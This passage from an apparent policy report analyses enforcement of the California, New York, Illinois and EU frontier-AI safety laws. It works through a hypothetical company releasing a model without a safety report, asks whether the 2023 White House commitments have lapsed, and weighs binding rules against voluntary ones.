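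In California, only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. A campaign group that thinks a company has broken the act can publish its accusation or write to the attorney general. A missing report would be the easiest breach for an outsider to demonstrate. Showing that a company ignored its own framework takes more work, because someone has to compare the framework with the system card and find a specific rule that the company didn't follow. If the rule is ambiguous, the company will probably offer a different interpretation.

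By December 2026 only the European and Californian duties had begun. Much of what regulators do under them is confidential, so lawsuits and fines are an incomplete record of enforcement. The authorities must protect documents they obtain under the EU act. In California, incident reports and internal risk assessments are exempt from public-records requests. The state's first annual report on incidents is due from 1 January 2027, but it will be anonymised and aggregated, so the public may learn how many incidents the state reviewed but not which companies reported them.

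New York and Illinois will also have a simpler rule, which requires a large developer to file a statement with basic facts about its ownership and contacts before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. Officials can impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day the statement is missing. The penalty is small, but officials can impose it without proof that a model is dangerous. Both states will publish a list of the companies that have filed.

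### An example: a model without a safety report

Suppose an American company with $20 billion in annual revenue has signed the White House and Seoul commitments and trains a model using 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In March 2027, it offers the model to the public in Europe and the United States, calls it a "preview" and publishes no safety report for six weeks.

Neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments set a date for the report, so critics and the company would argue over whether it was late, and no official would rule on the dispute. The company might lose some customers, or face a consumer protection case if it had told them something false.

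The missing report does not by itself breach Article 53 or 55 of the EU AI Act. If the company carried out proper adversarial tests, reduced the risks it found and kept full records, it could show these to the AI Office without publishing them. If it had not done the tests, it would be at serious risk of a fine. A fine of 3% of annual revenue would be $600 million, or about 11 days of revenue.

In California and New York, the company broke the law on the day of release, and calling the model a "preview" is unlikely to excuse it. Illinois delayed its framework and audit duties until 2028 but not the duty to report on each model, so the company appears to have broken that law too. If each attorney general sued over one first violation and won the maximum, the company would pay $3 million, or about 80 minutes of revenue. It might owe more if its own framework promised a report at release, since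 failing to follow the framework is a separate ground for a penalty.

From 2028, the Illinois auditor would also have to describe and explain a material breach like this one in a report that the company must publish. That report could harm a large company more than the fine.

Small changes in the facts would alter the result. If the company had used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train the model, none of the state acts would apply, but the EU would still presume that the model posed systemic risk. If the company had published a report on time that falsely claimed outside evaluators had found no problems, it would have met the deadline but broken the rule against misleading statements. If it had used the model only internally, it would not have to publish a report on the model, but it would have to send the states summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use.

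### Have the 2023 commitments expired?

The companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 said they intended them to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". A company that wanted to abandon a commitment could claim that such regulations are now in force.

The first difficulty is deciding which regulations count. The commitments don't mention the United States in this clause, so a company could point to the EU act or to SB 53. But the White House promised in the same document to pursue bipartisan legislation, which implies federal law. Congress has not passed an equivalent of the state acts, so on this reading the commitments clearly remain in effect. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act in July 2026, he complained that Congress and the president had been "unwilling" to enact such a law, as quoted in WTTW's *Pritzker Signs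 Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026).

Even if state law counts, the issues are not substantially the same.

| White House commitment | Do the three state acts deal with the same issue? |
|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | In part: companies must describe and follow their own methods, but need not red-team or test for bias |
| 2. Sharing information | In part: companies report incidents to the state, but need not share risks with one another |
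| 3. Protecting model weights | In part: companies must describe and follow their own security practices |
| 4. Rewards for finding flaws | No |
| 5. Marking AI-made content | No |
| 6. Public reports | In part: catastrophic risks and intended uses, but not bias or general limitations |
| 7. Research on societal risks | No |
| 8. AI for society's challenges | No |

The EU act is closer than California's law to the voluntary commitments on red-teaming, because it requires adversarial testing, but further from them on public reports. A company could argue that the EU act covers commitment 1 and California's law covers commitment 6. Even together, the provisions compared here do not require it to reward outsiders for finding flaws or to support research on cancer detection.

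The company might argue instead that each commitment lapses separately when a law covers its subject. The wording does not fit this reading, because it refers to "these voluntary commitments" together. The argument would also gain the company little, because where a state act covers a promise, the company has to do the same thing anyway. It would matter mainly for the parts the law leaves out, such as reporting on bias, where the claim is weakest.

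Another weakness of the clause is that the companies wrote that they "intend" the commitments to remain in effect, which is less firm than promising that they will. A company could announce that its intentions had changed, but it would then be withdrawing openly and could not blame the new laws.

AGORA's copy of the Seoul commitments has no expiry clause. For the ten companies that signed both the Seoul and the 2023 White House commitments, most of the 2023 promises would therefore survive in some form even if the White House text had lapsed. Anthropic still listed its voluntary commitments in July 2026, half a year after SB 53 took effect, so at least one signatory doesn't treat the law as a replacement for them.

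### Are binding rules better?

The main argument for binding rules is that voluntary reporting was uneven. California's legislators acknowledged that major developers had made it an industry practice to publish frameworks, but found that not all of them reported enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public. The White House signatories' patchy reporting up to 2024 and Z.ai's overdue framework support that finding.

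Legal duties also help careful companies compete with less careful rivals. If one company delays a release to finish its report, it may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't wait. A legal deadline removes much of that disadvantage if the law covers the competitor and the penalty is large enough to make it comply.

Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois act in the state's House, compared AI with cars, electricity and air travel. In remarks reported by the Daily Herald, he argued that governments built safeguards so that people could trust these technologies, rather than banning them or leaving them alone. The comparison is a fair reason to regulate AI, but it offers little help with the details, because regulators know much more about how aircraft fail than about how to test whether a model is hiding its abilities.

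That uncertainty is a serious argument against detailed rules, which could soon be outdated. But New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, objected that the first version of the RAISE Act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). California addresses both problems by letting each company write its own framework and then holding it to what it wrote. This approach adapts well to new science, but it also lets companies choose easy standards.

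Industry lawyers disagree about whether separate state laws are a burden. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call them an "emerging patchwork". Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, considers the three acts similar enough to form a de facto national standard, because developers will offer their models in all three states. For now, the second view is more convincing. A company can meet all three deadlines by reporting every incident within 72 hours, and it can use one system card for all three reports. Separate laws could become a burden if New York's regulator adds its own requirements or if other states use different definitions.

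The Trump administration has opposed burdensome state rules. In December 2025, the president issued an executive order to challenge state AI laws, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, according to Alston & Bird. An executive order doesn't repeal state laws, but Congress could override these laws, and SB 53 provides that it won't apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress did so without setting equivalent duties, only companies' voluntary promises would remain. Illinois tried to guard against a weaker substitute in one respect, by letting a company comply through federal rules only if those rules also require independent audits.

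Another objection is that companies may do no more than the minimum the rules require. A company's lawyers might advise it to publish only the summaries that SB 53 requires, since any additional claim could later turn out to be misleading. The exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith reduces this risk, as does competition for customers who want detailed system cards. But the state acts only encourage companies to go beyond the minimum, and the voluntary commitments are still the only one of these texts under which most American companies have promised to report publicly on bias or adversarial testing.

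The low penalties weaken the case for the state acts more than any flaw in their wording. A company that expects to earn tens of millions of dollars a day from a new model could accept a $1 million fine to release it before the report is ready. The European fines are large enough to change that decision, but they punish failures that the public may never hear about. A state could make its law more effective by raising the penalty with each day of delay. New York and Illinois already do this, on a much smaller scale, for companies that fail to file a disclosure statement.
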